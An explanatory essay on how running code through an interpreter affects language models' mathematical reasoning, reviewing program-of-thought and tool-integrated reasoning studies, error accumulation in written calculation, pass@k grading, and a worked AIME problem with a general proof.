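# Code execution in mathematical reasoning by language models: what it adds to computation and to theoretical argument

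## Reasoning in words, in code, and in both

A large language model produces text one small piece at a time. When it works out 486 × 243 in text, it predicts the digits of the product much as it predicts the next word of a sentence, and nothing in the process guarantees that they are right. A Python interpreter, the program that runs Python code, gives the exact product every time. Since 2022, researchers have been combining the two. The model writes code, an interpreter outside the model runs it, and the output goes back to the model or straight to the user. The outside program is usually called a "code interpreter", and leaving a calculation to it is called "offloading".

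Code execution has brought large gains on problems that end in long or exact calculation. Its value is more doubtful for questions that ask for a definition, a general argument or a proof, since it may not be obvious what code to run.

### What the model writes and what comes back

Chain-of-thought is step-by-step reasoning that a model writes in words, with no outside tool. Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, got existing models to do this by placing a few worked solutions before the question. In one of their examples, a cafeteria has 23 apples, uses 20 for lunch and buys 6 more. The model answered 27 after seeing an example with only a bare answer, but after seeing one with the steps written out, it wrote that 23 − 20 = 3 and 3 + 6 = 9. Because no code runs, the model produces every number in the chain itself, and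 later steps can build on a wrong one. When Wei and colleagues read 50 wrong solutions from LaMDA, a Google model, they judged 46% of them almost correct, with only a calculator error, a mix-up of symbols or one missing step. The rest had errors in understanding or coherence.

In November 2022 two groups proposed nearly the same remedy for the calculator errors. Both separated setting up a problem from calculating its answer, and left only the setting-up to the model. In program-of-thought, the model writes one program, the interpreter runs it, and the program's output is the answer. Program-aided language models, or PAL, work the same way. Gao, Madaan and colleagues (2022), in *PAL*, use a bakery as their example. The bakers bake 200 loaves, sell 93 in the morning and 39 in the afternoon, and a grocery store returns 6. How many loaves are left? A program for this could read:

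```python
baked = 200
sold_morning = 93
sold_afternoon = 39
returned = 6
answer = baked - sold_morning - sold_afternoon + returned
```

In the PAL paper's showcase example, a problem about loaves of bread, the interpreter returns the correct answer, 74, while chain-of-thought arrives at 62. The chain-of-thought calculates 93 + 39 = 132 and then 200 − 132 − 6 = 62. The arithmetic is correct, but the model set the problem up wrongly, subtracting the 6 returned loaves when it should have added them. Running code could not have fixed this, because an interpreter would have evaluated the wrong expression just as exactly. Writing the solution as code might have prevented the error. Gao and colleagues found that meaningful variable names matter a great deal to the method, presumably because they keep each number tied to the thing it counts.

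In *Program of Thoughts Prompting*, Chen, Ma and colleagues (2022) chose examples where the calculation itself is the obstacle. One is an iteration of 50 steps, which takes a few lines of code. Another is a cubic equation for an interest rate, which the program solves with SymPy, a computer algebra system (software that manipulates exact mathematical objects). For some questions, a single program was not enough. In one, two trains set off towards each other, and the program outputs the time until they meet, 2.05 hours, but the multiple-choice options are times of day. The researchers fed the 2.05 back to the model, which then worked out in words that 2.05 hours after 11 AM is 1:03 PM. Only one of their eight datasets needed this extra step.

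Tool-integrated reasoning makes that step routine. The model reasons in words, breaks off to write code, reads the output and continues, as many times as the problem needs. Gou, Shao and colleagues (2023), in *ToRA*, write the resulting record as r₁a₁o₁r₂a₂o₂…rₙ, where each r is a passage of reasoning, each a is a program and each o is its output. The loop is simple:

1. The model writes a passage of reasoning. If the passage contains a final answer, the loop stops.
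2. Otherwise the model writes a program.
3. The interpreter runs the program, and the system adds the output to the text.
4. The model carries on from the longer text, and may change course in light of the output.

Gou and colleagues allowed at most three programs per problem. Later systems allow many more and preserve the interpreter's memory between calls, so later programs can use variables defined in earlier ones. The interpreter returns printed output or, if the code fails, an error message.

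A model with access to the loop may still use it badly. In *Teaching Thinking Models to Reason with Tools*, Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compare two models with the same interpreter on a problem that Burnside's lemma solves. The lemma counts arrangements when those that differ only by a symmetry count as one. The count is the average, over all the symmetries, of the number of arrangements each symmetry leaves unchanged. Qwen3-30B-Thinking, an open model from Alibaba, reasoned in words and got 2420/32 = 75.625, which must be wrong because the average has to be a whole number. It then wrote a single program that contained the same faulty assumptions and used integer division, which dropped the fraction, and it answered 75. A version that Cheng and colleagues had trained to alternate between words and code computed the pieces as it went and got the correct answer, 88.

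### Computational and theoretical questions

A computational question is one that a finite calculation or search can answer once somebody has set it up. A theoretical question needs a concept, a general argument or a proof, but no numerical calculation. Cheng and colleagues observe that tools tend to help more with problems whose difficulty lies in their computational structure than with problems that require a conceptual insight.

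The division between problems suited to code and problems suited to argument only partly matches the one between applied and pure mathematics. Many applied questions are computational, but an engineer who asks whether a design stays stable under every load in some range needs a general argument, which testing a thousand loads does not supply. Other questions require a derivation before there is anything to compute. *Understanding Tool-Integrated Reasoning* (2025) describes a model that first reasoned from an abstract geometry problem to an equation, and only then had a task suited to the interpreter.

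Some questions in pure mathematics call for a search. *Sum of Three Cubes*, a page from Epoch AI, a research group that measures AI progress, describes the old question of which positive whole numbers are the sum of three cubes, if negative numbers are allowed. The number 3 is one, since it equals both 1³ + 1³ + 1³ and 4³ + 4³ + (−5)³. A computer can search for such a triple for any particular number, and finding one settles the question for that number, but a failed search doesn't show that none exists. Proving that numbers with a remainder of 4 or 5 when divided by 9 have no such triple takes a short argument about remainders rather than a search.

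### Two ways to mark a solution, and a way to count attempts

Final-answer grading checks only whether the stated answer is right, which a computer can do with few computing resources. Proof grading checks whether the written argument is complete and valid, and usually needs an expert or a second model. Olympiad judges score proofs from 0 to 7, with little credit for partial progress. Automatic graders can follow similar rules. For example, one set of grading instructions in *QED-Nano* (2026) gives the validity of the reasoning priority over the problem's own marking scheme.

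A model can reach the correct answer through an invalid argument. *The Open Proof Corpus* (Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues, 2025) took competition problems with numerical answers and had human judges check the arguments in solutions that reached the right number. The judges were former contestants at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) or finalists in their countries' selections for it. When credit also required a valid proof, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro lost about 8% of its final-answer accuracy and OpenAI's o3 lost almost 30%, although the two had started from similar scores. *Not All Proofs Are Equal* (2026) reports that the newer Gemini 3 Flash also produces solutions that reach the correct answer without justifying it.

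A small answer makes this easier. One problem from the 2024 IMO asks how many attempts a snail needs to be sure of crossing a grid of hidden monsters, and the answer is 3. Epoch AI's *Evaluating Grok 4's math capabilities* describes ten attempts at the problem by xAI's Grok 4 model. Several would have passed final-answer grading because they gave the right number, but they relied on a strategy that fails whenever two monsters are diagonally adjacent.

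Most of the evidence on code execution rests on final answers. *Evaluating Intermediate Reasoning of Code-Assisted Large Language Models for Mathematics* (2025) criticizes earlier work for mostly judging programs by their output and paying little attention to their quality. Some of the programs it examined were brute-force searches or relied on memorized information.

Scores also depend on how many attempts a model gets. Pass@k is the share of problems a model solves in at least one of k sampled attempts. In one test by Epoch AI, GPT-5 Pro solved six of 48 research-level problems in each of two runs, and eight different problems across both. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* therefore gives its pass@2 as 17%, against 13% for a single run.

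To estimate pass@k with less noise, Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, draw a larger number n of attempts at each problem and count the correct ones, c. The estimate for that problem is

1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. This is the chance that k attempts, picked at random from the n, include at least one correct one. Averaging over the problems gives the score. Suppose a model solves a problem in 2 of 100 attempts. Its pass@1 on that problem is 2%, its pass@10 is about 19% and its pass@50 about 75%.

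Those last figures assume that the correct attempt is always recognized, which isn't the case in ordinary use. Numerical answers can also be right by chance. In *Beyond Pass@k*, Dragoi, Pintilie and colleagues (2025) gave an untuned model 8,192 attempts at each of a set of probability problems with only 30 possible answers. The model solved every problem, which they attribute largely to chance. They propose counting a problem as solved only if some minimum share of the attempts is correct. With a minimum of 20%, the model with 2 correct attempts in 100 would get no credit.

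### One problem, asked for a number and asked for a proof

The American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) is a high-school contest with whole-number answers. Epoch AI's version of Problem 15 from the first 2025 paper is to count the ordered triples of positive integers a, b, c, each at most 3⁶ = 729, for which a³ + b³ + c³ is a multiple of 3⁷ = 2187. The original required only the last three digits of the count. Without code, Grok 4 got the problem right in 2 of 100 attempts. The problem is easy with code, which is one reason Epoch AI objects to Python on contests meant for pen and paper.

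There are 729³, or about 387 million, triples to check. A program can avoid most of that work if it first tabulates the remainders that cubes leave, then takes every pair of remainders and looks up how many cubes complete the sum:

```python
from collections import Counter

def T(m):
    M = 3**m
    cubes = Counter(a**3 % M for a in range(1, 3**(m-1) + 1))
    return sum(n * k * cubes.get(-(r + s) % M, 0)
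               for r, n in cubes.items()
               for s, k in cubes.items())

print(T(7))
```

It prints 885735. *2025 AIME I Problem 15*, from the mathematics teaching site LIVE by Po-Shen Loh, derives the same number by hand, roughly as follows.

When divided by 9, the cube of a multiple of 3 leaves remainder 0, and any other cube leaves 1 or 8, which can be counted as −1. The cubes of a, b and c must sum to a multiple of 9. If exactly one of the three numbers is not a multiple of 3, the sum leaves ±1. If none of them is a multiple of 3, it leaves ±1 or ±3. Neither case gives a multiple of 9, so either exactly one of a, b and c is divisible by 3, or all three are.

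If exactly one of the three numbers is a multiple of 3, there are 3 choices for its position and 243 for its value. One of the other two can be any of the 486 non-multiples up to 729. The cube of the last number, b, must then leave a particular remainder on division by 2187, and exactly one b satisfies this. If two non-multiples b and d have cubes with the same remainder, then 3⁷ divides b³ − d³ = (b − d)(b² + bd + d²). Since b and d leave the same remainder on division by 3, the second factor is divisible by 3 but not by 9. So 3⁶ divides b − d, which means b = d, because numbers from 1 to 729 differ by less than 3⁶. The 486 non-multiples therefore have 486 different cube remainders. There are exactly 486 remainders of the right type (+1 or −1 on division by 9), so each occurs once. This case contributes 3 · 243 · 486 = 354,294 triples.

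If all three are divisible by 3, we can write a = 3x, b = 3y, c = 3z, with x, y and z at most 243. Then x³ + y³ + z³ must be a multiple of 81. Only the remainders of x, y and z on division by 27 matter, and each remainder occurs 9 times in the range, so the count is 9³ = 729 times the number of suitable triples up to 27. By the earlier reasoning, 3 · 9 · 18 = 486 of these smaller triples contain exactly one multiple of 3. In another 243, all three numbers are multiples of 3, which makes 729 triples. This case therefore contributes 729 · 729 = 531,441, and the total is 885,735.

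A stranger solution appears on the Art of Problem Solving community wiki page *2025 AIME I Problems/Problem 15*. According to a note there, a contributor got it from ChatGPT just after the contest. The solution writes the count as a sum of 2187 terms and gets 3¹¹ = 177,147 triples from the claim that all but one of the terms vanish. Somebody then ran a simple program, saw that the true count was five times larger, and multiplied the result by 5. The last three digits are now correct, 735, so the solution gets full marks under final-answer grading. The argument is still wrong, because it gives 3 triples when applied to triples up to 3 whose cubes sum to a multiple of 9, and there are 7.

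Now ask for a proof. Let T(m) be the number of triples up to 3^(m−1) whose cubes sum to a multiple of 3^m, so that the contest problem asks for T(7). Prove that for every m from 5 up,

T(m) = 2 · 3^(2m−3) + 729 · T(m−3).

The script can compute any case of moderate size. It gives T(2) = 7 and T(5) = 9,477, which match the formula, since 2 · 3⁷ + 729 · 7 = 4,374 + 5,103 = 9,477. It can also confirm the formula for m = 6, 7 and 8. These checks don't prove the claim, which covers infinitely many values of m. A proof assistant, software that checks every step of a formal proof, could verify an argument for all of them, but a person or a program has to produce that argument.

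Much of the argument carries over from the contest problem. Remainders on division by 9 rule out the same cases. When exactly one number is divisible by 3, there are 3 choices for which number it is, 3^(m−2) choices for its value, and 2 · 3^(m−2) choices for the value of one of the others. The factorization of b³ − d³ again fixes the last number, so this case contributes 2 · 3^(2m−3) to the count.

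When all three are divisible by 3, dividing by 3 leaves x, y and z at most 3^(m−2), with cubes that must sum to a multiple of 3^k, where k = m − 3. Adding a multiple of 3^(k−1) to x changes its cube as follows:

(x + 3^(k−1)t)³ = x³ + 3^k·x²t + 3^(2k−1)·xt² + 3^(3k−3)·t³.

If k is at least 2, every term after x³ is a multiple of 3^k, so only the remainder when x is divided by 3^(k−1) matters. Each such remainder occurs 9 times in the range, so every triple counted in T(m−3) corresponds to 9³ = 729 triples here, which completes the proof.

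The formula applies only from m = 5 up because k must be at least 2. At m = 4, k is 1 and the last term is t³, which need not be a multiple of 3. The formula would give 486 + 729 · T(1) = 1,215, while the script counts 729. Running the script at m = 4 would reveal this exception, but only the expansion shows that there are none at larger m.

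## Why running a program beats describing the calculation

A program-of-thought solution differs from a chain-of-thought in two ways. The model writes Python instead of English, and an interpreter does the calculation instead of the model. Either change could explain the higher scores. Writing a program might make the model set the problem up more carefully, as it may have done with the returned loaves, in which case the code would help even if nobody ran it. Or the interpreter might avoid the model's calculation mistakes.

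*Is Code Better Than Language for Algorithmic Reasoning?* (Tong, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tested the two changes separately on algorithmic problems and found that almost all of the gain came from running the code.

### How mistakes build up in a written calculation

Suppose a calculation starts at 7 and repeatedly doubles the number and subtracts 3, giving 7, 11, 19, 35, 67, 131. A model working in words predicts each number and then uses it as the input to the next step. If it writes 36 instead of 35, it continues with 69 and 135, so the error grows from 1 to 4 even though every later step is correct. *Quantifying the Stability of Multi-Step Reasoning via Error Amplification* (2026) describes a mismatch behind this. During training, the model predicts each step from correct earlier steps, but in use it continues from its own steps, including the wrong ones.

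Suppose each step is right with probability p, independently of the others, and the model never corrects itself. The probability that all n steps are right is then pⁿ. Chen and colleagues give the example of 50 additions at 90% accuracy each, which leaves less than a 1% chance of a correct result. Other values work out as follows:

| Accuracy per step | 5 steps | 50 steps | 500 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
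| 90% | 59% | 0.5% | practically 0 |
| 99% | 95% | 61% | 0.7% |
| 99.9% | 99.5% | 95% | 61% |

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) calculates how many steps a model can complete before its chance of an error-free run falls to a given level, s. If the model gets each step right with probability p, the answer is about ln(s)/ln(p). A model that is right 99% of the time therefore has a 50% chance of completing about 69 steps without an error, while one that is right 99.9% of the time has the same chance of completing about 693. A small improvement in per-step accuracy thus makes much longer calculations possible.

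A real model's accuracy per step, p, isn't constant. Sinha and colleagues gave models a list of common five-letter words, each paired with a whole number between −99 and 99. At every turn the model received one word and had to add its number to a running total, without writing any reasoning. All but the two smallest models were almost perfect on the first turn. Yet even the best, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs within 15 turns. With a constant accuracy of 99% per turn, it would have taken 69 turns for that to happen.

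Accuracy fell partly because the text grew longer and partly because it contained the model's own earlier mistakes. To isolate the effect of the mistakes, the researchers rewrote the earlier turns to contain a chosen share of wrong totals. The more errors they planted, the less accurate the model was at turn 100, even though they scored only whether it updated the previous total correctly. Larger models had the same weakness, but "thinking" models, which produce long reasoning before they answer, did not. Thinking models also completed far more steps. GPT-5 carried out more than 2,100 in a single turn, and the next best model, Claude 4 Sonnet, carried out 432. By the simple formula, 2,100 steps corresponds to about one error in 3,000 steps.

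Models that work through a calculation in text make mistakes in following the steps as well as in the arithmetic. In *When LLMs Stop Following Steps*, Panda, Kadasi and colleagues (2026) gave 15 open models complete recipes for a calculation, with lines such as "S₅ = S₄ / S₂", so the models had nothing to plan. Average accuracy fell from 63% on recipes of 5 steps to 20% on recipes of 95. Accuracy also fell by 24 points when a step could use values from up to seven steps back instead of only the latest one. In the models that showed their work, arithmetic slips were the most common first error, but the share of first errors that came from using the wrong value or skipping a step rose from 22.5% to 36.3% as the recipes grew longer. Outputs with no usable answer made up 43% of the failures at 95 steps.

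The fall from 63% to 20% is much smaller than it would be under pⁿ. A score of 63% after 5 steps corresponds to about 91% accuracy per step, and at that rate only about 0.02% of the 95-step recipes would be correct. The average probably combines very different rates. Models did about 35 points better on recipes made of additions or subtractions than on multiplications or divisions, so the easy recipes could still succeed at lengths where the hard ones fail. A wrong step also doesn't always ruin the answer, since later steps may never use its value.

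An interpreter avoids all of these problems. It stores each value under its name, executes every line in order, and adds whole numbers exactly, however many there are. A loop of 2,100 additions is no riskier than a loop of 5. The model still has to write the loop correctly, but the loop is the same few lines for both.

### The first results, and what they left open

On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, Gao and colleagues raised the score of Codex, an OpenAI model trained on code, from 65.6% with chain-of-thought to 72.0% with PAL. They then made a harder version, GSM-Hard, by replacing one number in each problem with a random number of up to seven digits. Codex's score fell to 23.1% with chain-of-thought, but only to 61.2% with PAL. Chen and colleagues found a similar gain on FinQA, a set of questions about company financial reports that often involve figures in the millions. Codex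 scored 40.4% with chain-of-thought and 64.5% with program-of-thought.

One GSM-Hard problem is adapted from a question about a bumper-car rink with 12 red cars, 2 fewer green cars than red, three times as many blue cars as green, and some yellow cars. The rink has 75 cars in all, and Codex correctly answered that 23 are yellow. The harder version changes the number of red cars to 9,318,738. Codex followed the same steps but got the final subtraction wrong, writing −55,828,829 instead of −46,593,607. Gao and colleagues compared 25 such pairs of solutions and found nearly identical reasoning in 16, which suggests that large numbers mostly caused errors in the arithmetic rather than in the plan.

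The example also shows a weakness in the test, since a rink can't have a negative number of cars. The answer key could favour PAL too, because for most problems Gao and colleagues got the new answer by putting the new number into a program that PAL had written for the original. They checked 25 of these programs by hand and found no mistakes, but a program that reached the original answer by luck could still put a wrong answer in the key for the harder problem.

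Models have since come close to perfect scores on the standard tests of that period, which leaves little room for any method to show an advantage. In Chen and colleagues' results, GPT-4 already scored 92.0% on GSM8K when reasoning in words and 97.2% when using programs. On SVAMP, another set of simple word problems, it scored 97.0% and 97.4%.

These comparisons changed the form of the solution and the means of calculation at the same time. Gao and colleagues tried to separate the two by asking Codex to write the program and then state its output without an interpreter. The score on GSM8K dropped from 72.0% to 23.2%, not far above the 19.7% that Codex scored when it answered with no reasoning. But Codex had to give the output immediately after the code, without the intermediate steps that chain-of-thought allows. The experiment therefore shows that Codex couldn't reliably work out a program's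 output in one step, but it leaves open how well a model would do if it traced the program line by line.

Another early result seems to show that code helps with more than accurate arithmetic. When Chen and colleagues used a calculator to correct the equations in Codex's chain-of-thought solutions, the GSM8K score rose only from 63.1% to 65.4%, while program-of-thought scored 71.6%. If miscalculation were the whole problem, the calculator should have closed most of the gap. Chen and colleagues blame their rigid way of applying it, which missed many of the calculations. Writing a program may also have helped Codex set up some problems correctly.

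How a model writes the program matters. With single-letter variable names, PAL's score on GSM8K fell from 71.8% to 59.0%, below chain-of-thought. When Gao and colleagues had Codex compress each solution into a one-line expression, the score fell to 47.8%. Text-davinci-001, an early OpenAI model that was poor at writing code, solved 26.5% of the problems in words and only 8.6% with programs. The interpreter was equally reliable in all of these cases, but the programs were worse.

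### Planning apart from execution

Sprague, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *To CoT or Not to CoT?*, divided the work into planning and execution. To plan is to turn the question into a formal statement of its quantities and how they relate, and to execute is to work out the answer from that statement. For arithmetic problems the plan was a Python program. For logic problems it was a set of logical formulas, which a solver called Z3 can process. The model then either gave the answer straight after the plan or worked through the plan in words. In a further condition, Python or Z3 did the work. The accuracies for GPT-4o mini, in percent, were:

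| Method | GSM8K | GSM-Hard | ContextHub (logic) | FOLIO (logic) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate answer, no plan | 32.8 | 12.3 | 44.3 | 64.0 |
| Plan, then immediate answer | 39.3 | 17.4 | 56.2 | 63.5 |
| Plan, then steps in words | 92.0 | 51.5 | 63.2 | 70.4 |
| Plan, then solver | 90.5 | 70.4 | 90.7 | 62.6 |
| Ordinary chain-of-thought | 94.2 | 52.2 | 59.2 | 70.4 |

(The ContextHub column covers the easier of its two levels of deductive problems.)

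On the arithmetic problems in GSM8K, a plan alone added only 6.5 points, and working through it in words added another 53. So chain-of-thought helps there mostly by giving the model space to execute the plan. On GSM-Hard and ContextHub, using the solver did much better than working in words. Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta, showed the same pattern, gaining 18 points from the solver on GSM-Hard and 26 on ContextHub.

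The solver had no advantage on GSM8K, where the numbers are small and these models rarely miscalculate. On FOLIO, a set of logic problems in everyday English, it did worse than reasoning in words. Z3 failed to process a quarter of GPT-4o mini's plans, and Sprague and colleagues replaced the missing answers with random guesses. A badly written formula stops a solver, but not necessarily a model reasoning in words.

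Sprague and colleagues used different prompts for the plans that went to the solver and the plans that the model worked through itself. The plans were therefore of the same type but not necessarily identical, and some of the difference in results may come from better programs.

### One program, simulated and run

Tong and colleagues removed that difference. They collected three answers to each problem. For the first, a model reasoned in words, and the prompt forbade code. For the second, the model wrote a Python program and traced its execution in words. For the third, the researchers ran the same program in Python. Comparing the first two answers shows what the model gains by writing code, since it does the calculating both times. The second and third answers come from the same program, so any difference between them shows what the interpreter adds.

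The 1,113 problems came from 40 algorithmic tasks, including arithmetic, sorting, string matching, shortest paths through a network and integer programming. Six models attempted each problem three times, with different random seeds, for a total of 20,034 comparisons. The models were OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and Mistral's Codestral and Mixtral 8x22B.

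The models answered 17.21% of the tasks correctly when reasoning in words, 17.37% when simulating the code, and 48.84% when running it. Writing code without running it therefore added 0.15 percentage points (95% confidence interval −0.30 to 0.61), and running it added another 31.47 (29.20 to 33.71). Each of the six models gained at least 23 points from running the code. Writing code without running it had a small effect on every model, and the effect was negative for two. The advantage of running the code also grew as the tasks became harder.

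Running the program succeeded where simulating it failed in 33.08% of cases, and the reverse happened in 1.61%. The rest of the table follows by subtraction:

| | Simulation right | Simulation wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Program right when run** | 15.76% | 33.08% |
| **Program wrong when run** | 1.61% | 49.55% |

When the program was correct, the model still got a wrong answer about two times in three when it traced the program itself (33.08 out of 48.84). In half of all cases neither method worked, and the interpreter had no correct program to run. Of the programs that failed, 70% ran normally but returned a wrong answer, and the rest had syntax errors, crashed or ran out of time. These models often made mistakes in stating the problem, and running the program carried those mistakes into the answer.

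### When simulation could win

It may seem that running a program must always beat simulating it, but a model can notice that its program is wrong and still give the right answer. Tong and colleagues built a simple decision model around this trade-off. Let c be the share of programs that give the right answer when run. Let e be how often the model gets the answer wrong when it simulates one of these correct programs, and let r be how often it gets the answer right despite a faulty one. The advantage of running the code is

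c · e − (1 − c) · r.

The first term is the share of programs that are correct but for which simulation gives a wrong answer, and the second is the share that are faulty but for which simulation gives the right one. In the experiment, c was 0.488, e was about 0.68 and r was about 0.03, which gives the advantage of 31.47 points. The value of r may overstate the model's ability to repair code, because the model could have ignored the program and answered from the question.

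With those values of e and r, running the code would be more accurate than simulating it as long as more than about 4% of programs were correct. That threshold would rise to about 89% for a model that mistraced only 5% of correct programs and still reached the right answer for 40% of faulty ones. This matters for the strongest models, which calculate far more reliably in words than the six in the main experiment. The comparison also assumes that a model uses only one method, whereas a model that reads the interpreter's output before answering can use both.

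Tong and colleagues also give a mathematical reason to expect that writing a solution in words has no advantage over writing it in code. They model each solution as a core that determines the answer, such as a recurrence and its starting values, plus incidental details such as variable names or phrasing. They assume that code and words contain the same core, and that words add further incidental variation that carries no information about the answer. For any fixed linear rule that predicts the answer from the solution, the average squared error is the sum of a part that depends on the core and a penalty for relying on incidental details. The first part is the same for code and words, and the extra variation can only increase the penalty, so the error with code is never larger than the error with words.

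The conclusion depends heavily on the assumption that words add nothing relevant beyond the code. This is reasonable for a shortest-path problem, where the program contains the entire method, but much less reasonable for a proof, where the explanation may be the entire purpose. Tong and colleagues acknowledge that the model may fail when code omits something relevant or language carries useful information.

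Tong and colleagues tested the idea by having models translate their programs back into English, then giving the translation to a model along with the question. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 39.0% from the question alone, 52.0% with the translated program and 56.5% with its original reasoning in words, so the translation preserved most of the benefit. Their main test found no statistically significant difference between translated and original reasoning, but in a follow-up with varied translation prompts, Haiku's translations always did somewhat worse than the original reasoning.

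### How far the result reaches

Every task in the main experiment has a known algorithm and one checkable answer, but the gain from running code varied between tasks. On the six tasks classed as NP-hard, for which no known method stays fast as the problems grow, running the code raised accuracy from 16.8% to 69.7%. On ten other tasks, a quarter of the total, none of the three methods solved a single problem, so those tasks could not reveal any difference between reasoning in words and simulating code. Some of them involved sorting, which takes one line of Python, so the zeros may reflect the required answer format more than the difficulty of the algorithm.

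For each answer, the model wrote its reasoning or its program once, with no chance to read an error message and try again. The experiment therefore measures program-of-thought and provides little evidence about tool-integrated reasoning, in which a model might have repaired some of the failed programs.

The six models are also small or old by the standards of late 2026. Tong and colleagues ran a smaller test, with 350 problems, on two stronger models. GPT-5.4 scored 42.6% in words, 41.4% simulating code and 54.0% running it, which is the same pattern with a smaller gain. The last figure leaves out 26 problems, but counting them all as failures still gives 50%. The results for Claude Opus 4.6 don't support a firm conclusion. Its scores were 52.7%, 73.4% and 77.5%, but they cover 330, 158 and 138 answers, apparently because the scoring left out responses that it could not parse. The large rise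 from the first score to the second is therefore weak evidence that writing code helps by itself. Opus gave 174 correct answers in words and only 107 by running code.

Thinking models narrow the gap because they make fewer mistakes when they calculate in words. GPT-5's 2,100 error-free additions would have been enough for almost any school problem. An interpreter still handles longer calculations, and it saves the model from writing them out, which also helps when the length of the answer is limited.

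### A prediction about theoretical questions

If code helps because an interpreter executes it, it should add nothing to a request that requires no calculation, such as defining a continuous function or proving that there are infinitely many primes. A model could answer with a Python program that prints the definition or proof, but the interpreter would only return the text the model had written. Under the decision model, executing such a program can't correct any mistake, because the program doesn't calculate anything.

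Sprague and colleagues provide some indirect support, although they studied written reasoning, not code. Across 1,218 comparisons they collected from 110 papers, chain-of-thought beat immediate answers by an average of 14.2 points on symbolic tasks, 12.3 on mathematics and 6.9 on logic. On all other tasks, average accuracy rose only from 56.1% to 56.8%. In their own tests on MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice exam, at least half of the gain for each of 14 models came from items with an equals sign in the question or the response. They describe chain-of-thought as "a poor (but universal) approximation" to a symbolic solver. If even written reasoning helps mainly with symbolic problems, an interpreter seems unlikely to help with other kinds.

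However, that evidence comes from short-answer and multiple-choice questions, with hardly any from proofs. Theoretical questions may also contain easily overlooked calculations. The formula for T(m) needed a general argument, but a script could find the exception at m = 4. So the claim that code doesn't help with theoretical questions is still a prediction. Testing it requires questions that involve no useful calculation. Researchers could give these to the same model with and without an interpreter, or to versions of a model trained on solutions in words, in code and in both, as in the MAmmoTH project.

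## What code makes reachable within a limited budget

The experiments so far measured how often a model gets a problem right with and without an interpreter. In *Understanding Tool-Integrated Reasoning*, Lin and Xu (2025) make the stronger claim that an interpreter lets a model find solutions that it could not produce in words, even with many attempts. They support this with two theorems and an experiment.

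The claim responds to a worry about reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many problems and the attempts that earn a reward become more likely. In mathematics, the reward usually depends on the final answer. If a model never produces a correct solution to some kind of problem, there is nothing to reward, so training can only shift probability among solutions the model could already write. Lin and Xu take this idea from earlier work, which calls it the "invisible leash", and argue that code removes this limit.

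### Three meanings of "reachable"

A trajectory y is the full record of one attempt at a problem x, including any programs and their outputs. A model produces it with some probability p(y|x). Length is counted in tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes, each often a short word or part of one. Lin and Xu use three definitions:

- The support of a model is the set of trajectories with p(y|x) > 0.
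- Its empirical support, for a threshold ε, is the set of trajectories with p(y|x) ≥ ε.
- Its feasible support, for a budget of B tokens, is the set of strategies that it can carry out within the budget.

A strategy here means a core algorithm, regardless of how it is worded. It belongs to the feasible support if at least one trajectory that follows it has positive probability and uses at most B tokens. This count includes the problem statement, the text the model writes and everything the interpreter returns.

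Plain support is of little use for comparing models. A standard language model gives every next token some positive probability, so its support contains every correct solution that anyone could write down. Any real difference between models has to come from the threshold or the budget.

### Guessing an output

Suppose a problem requires the output of a hash function, which turns any input into a string of bits that looks random. Lin and Xu idealize this as a random oracle, a black box that picks a random output for each new input and repeats it whenever the same input comes back. A model with access to the box gets all m bits of the output in one call. A model without access has to guess them, and succeeds with probability 2^−m. If both systems contain the same language model, and y* is a trajectory that includes the correct output, then

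q(y*|x) = p(y*|x) · 2^−m,

where p is the probability with the tool and q the probability without it. With m = 256, a trajectory that the tool system produces half the time has a text-only probability of about 4 × 10^−78. Any threshold between these two values puts the trajectory in the empirical support of the tool system but not in that of the text-only system.

This shows less about mathematics than it may seem to, because a random oracle follows no rule. Nobody can calculate its output, so the box gives the model information it lacked. An interpreter running ordinary mathematical code adds no such information. Its output follows from the program, and a model with enough room and accuracy could work it out in words. The same is true of SHA-256, the real hash function that Lin and Xu give as an example. It is a published procedure of more than a thousand operations on 32-bit numbers, which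 a patient person could carry out on paper. The guessing argument fits a search engine better, because a model that doesn't know a fact has to look it up or guess. Lin and Xu extend the argument to search in an appendix.

The theorem also requires that the tool system can reach everything the text-only system can. Lin and Xu reason that a model can always choose not to use its tool. Their proof shows this for plain support, where it is almost automatic, but the theorem concerns empirical support. Suppose a text-only model writes a particular solution with probability 10%, and the threshold is 8%. If training leads the model to use code in half of its attempts and write as before in the rest, the solution's probability falls to 5%, below the threshold. Their argument therefore works only if the model forgoes the tool often enough to keep such solutions above the threshold.

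### A loop and its narration

The second theorem is about ordinary computation, so it bears more directly on mathematics. Consider a loop that checks every number from 1 to n:

```python
for i in range(1, n + 1):
    check(i)
```

The code takes a few dozen tokens whether n is ten or ten million. A model that makes the same checks in words must write something for each number. Lin and Xu draw the same contrast for Fibonacci numbers, searches through a network and systems of linear equations. If the written-out version of an algorithm grows with n, it exceeds the token budget once n is large enough, while the program still fits.

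Lin and Xu's proof shows that for every token budget, there is a problem size large enough to give the tool system the advantage. Their theorem, as worded, says instead that a single problem size gives the tool system the advantage at every budget. That can't be right, because a large enough budget lets the text-only model finish any fixed problem. For example, if each check takes 20 tokens in words, a thousand checks take 20,000 tokens, which is too many for a budget of 16,384 but fits within 32,768.

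The program's length stays constant only if the problem has a short description. In the linear-equations example, one library call solves a system with 1,000 unknowns, but the matrix has a million entries, and the problem statement counts towards the budget. Unless a formula generates the entries or the program reads them from a file, the problem statement exceeds the budget with or without code execution.

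Even when the theorem rules out one strategy for a text-only model, another can solve the problem within the budget. For the AIME problem about sums of three cubes, checking every triple in words would take billions of tokens, but the argument from remainders gets the same count in less than a page.

A token count also leaves out the program's running time. A program that tries every subset of n objects is a few lines long for any n. A model that writes out the same search in words, at 20 tokens per subset, exceeds a budget of 16,384 tokens at n = 10. A computer that tests ten million subsets a second finishes n = 30 in under two minutes, but needs about 30 hours for n = 40 and more than three years for n = 50.

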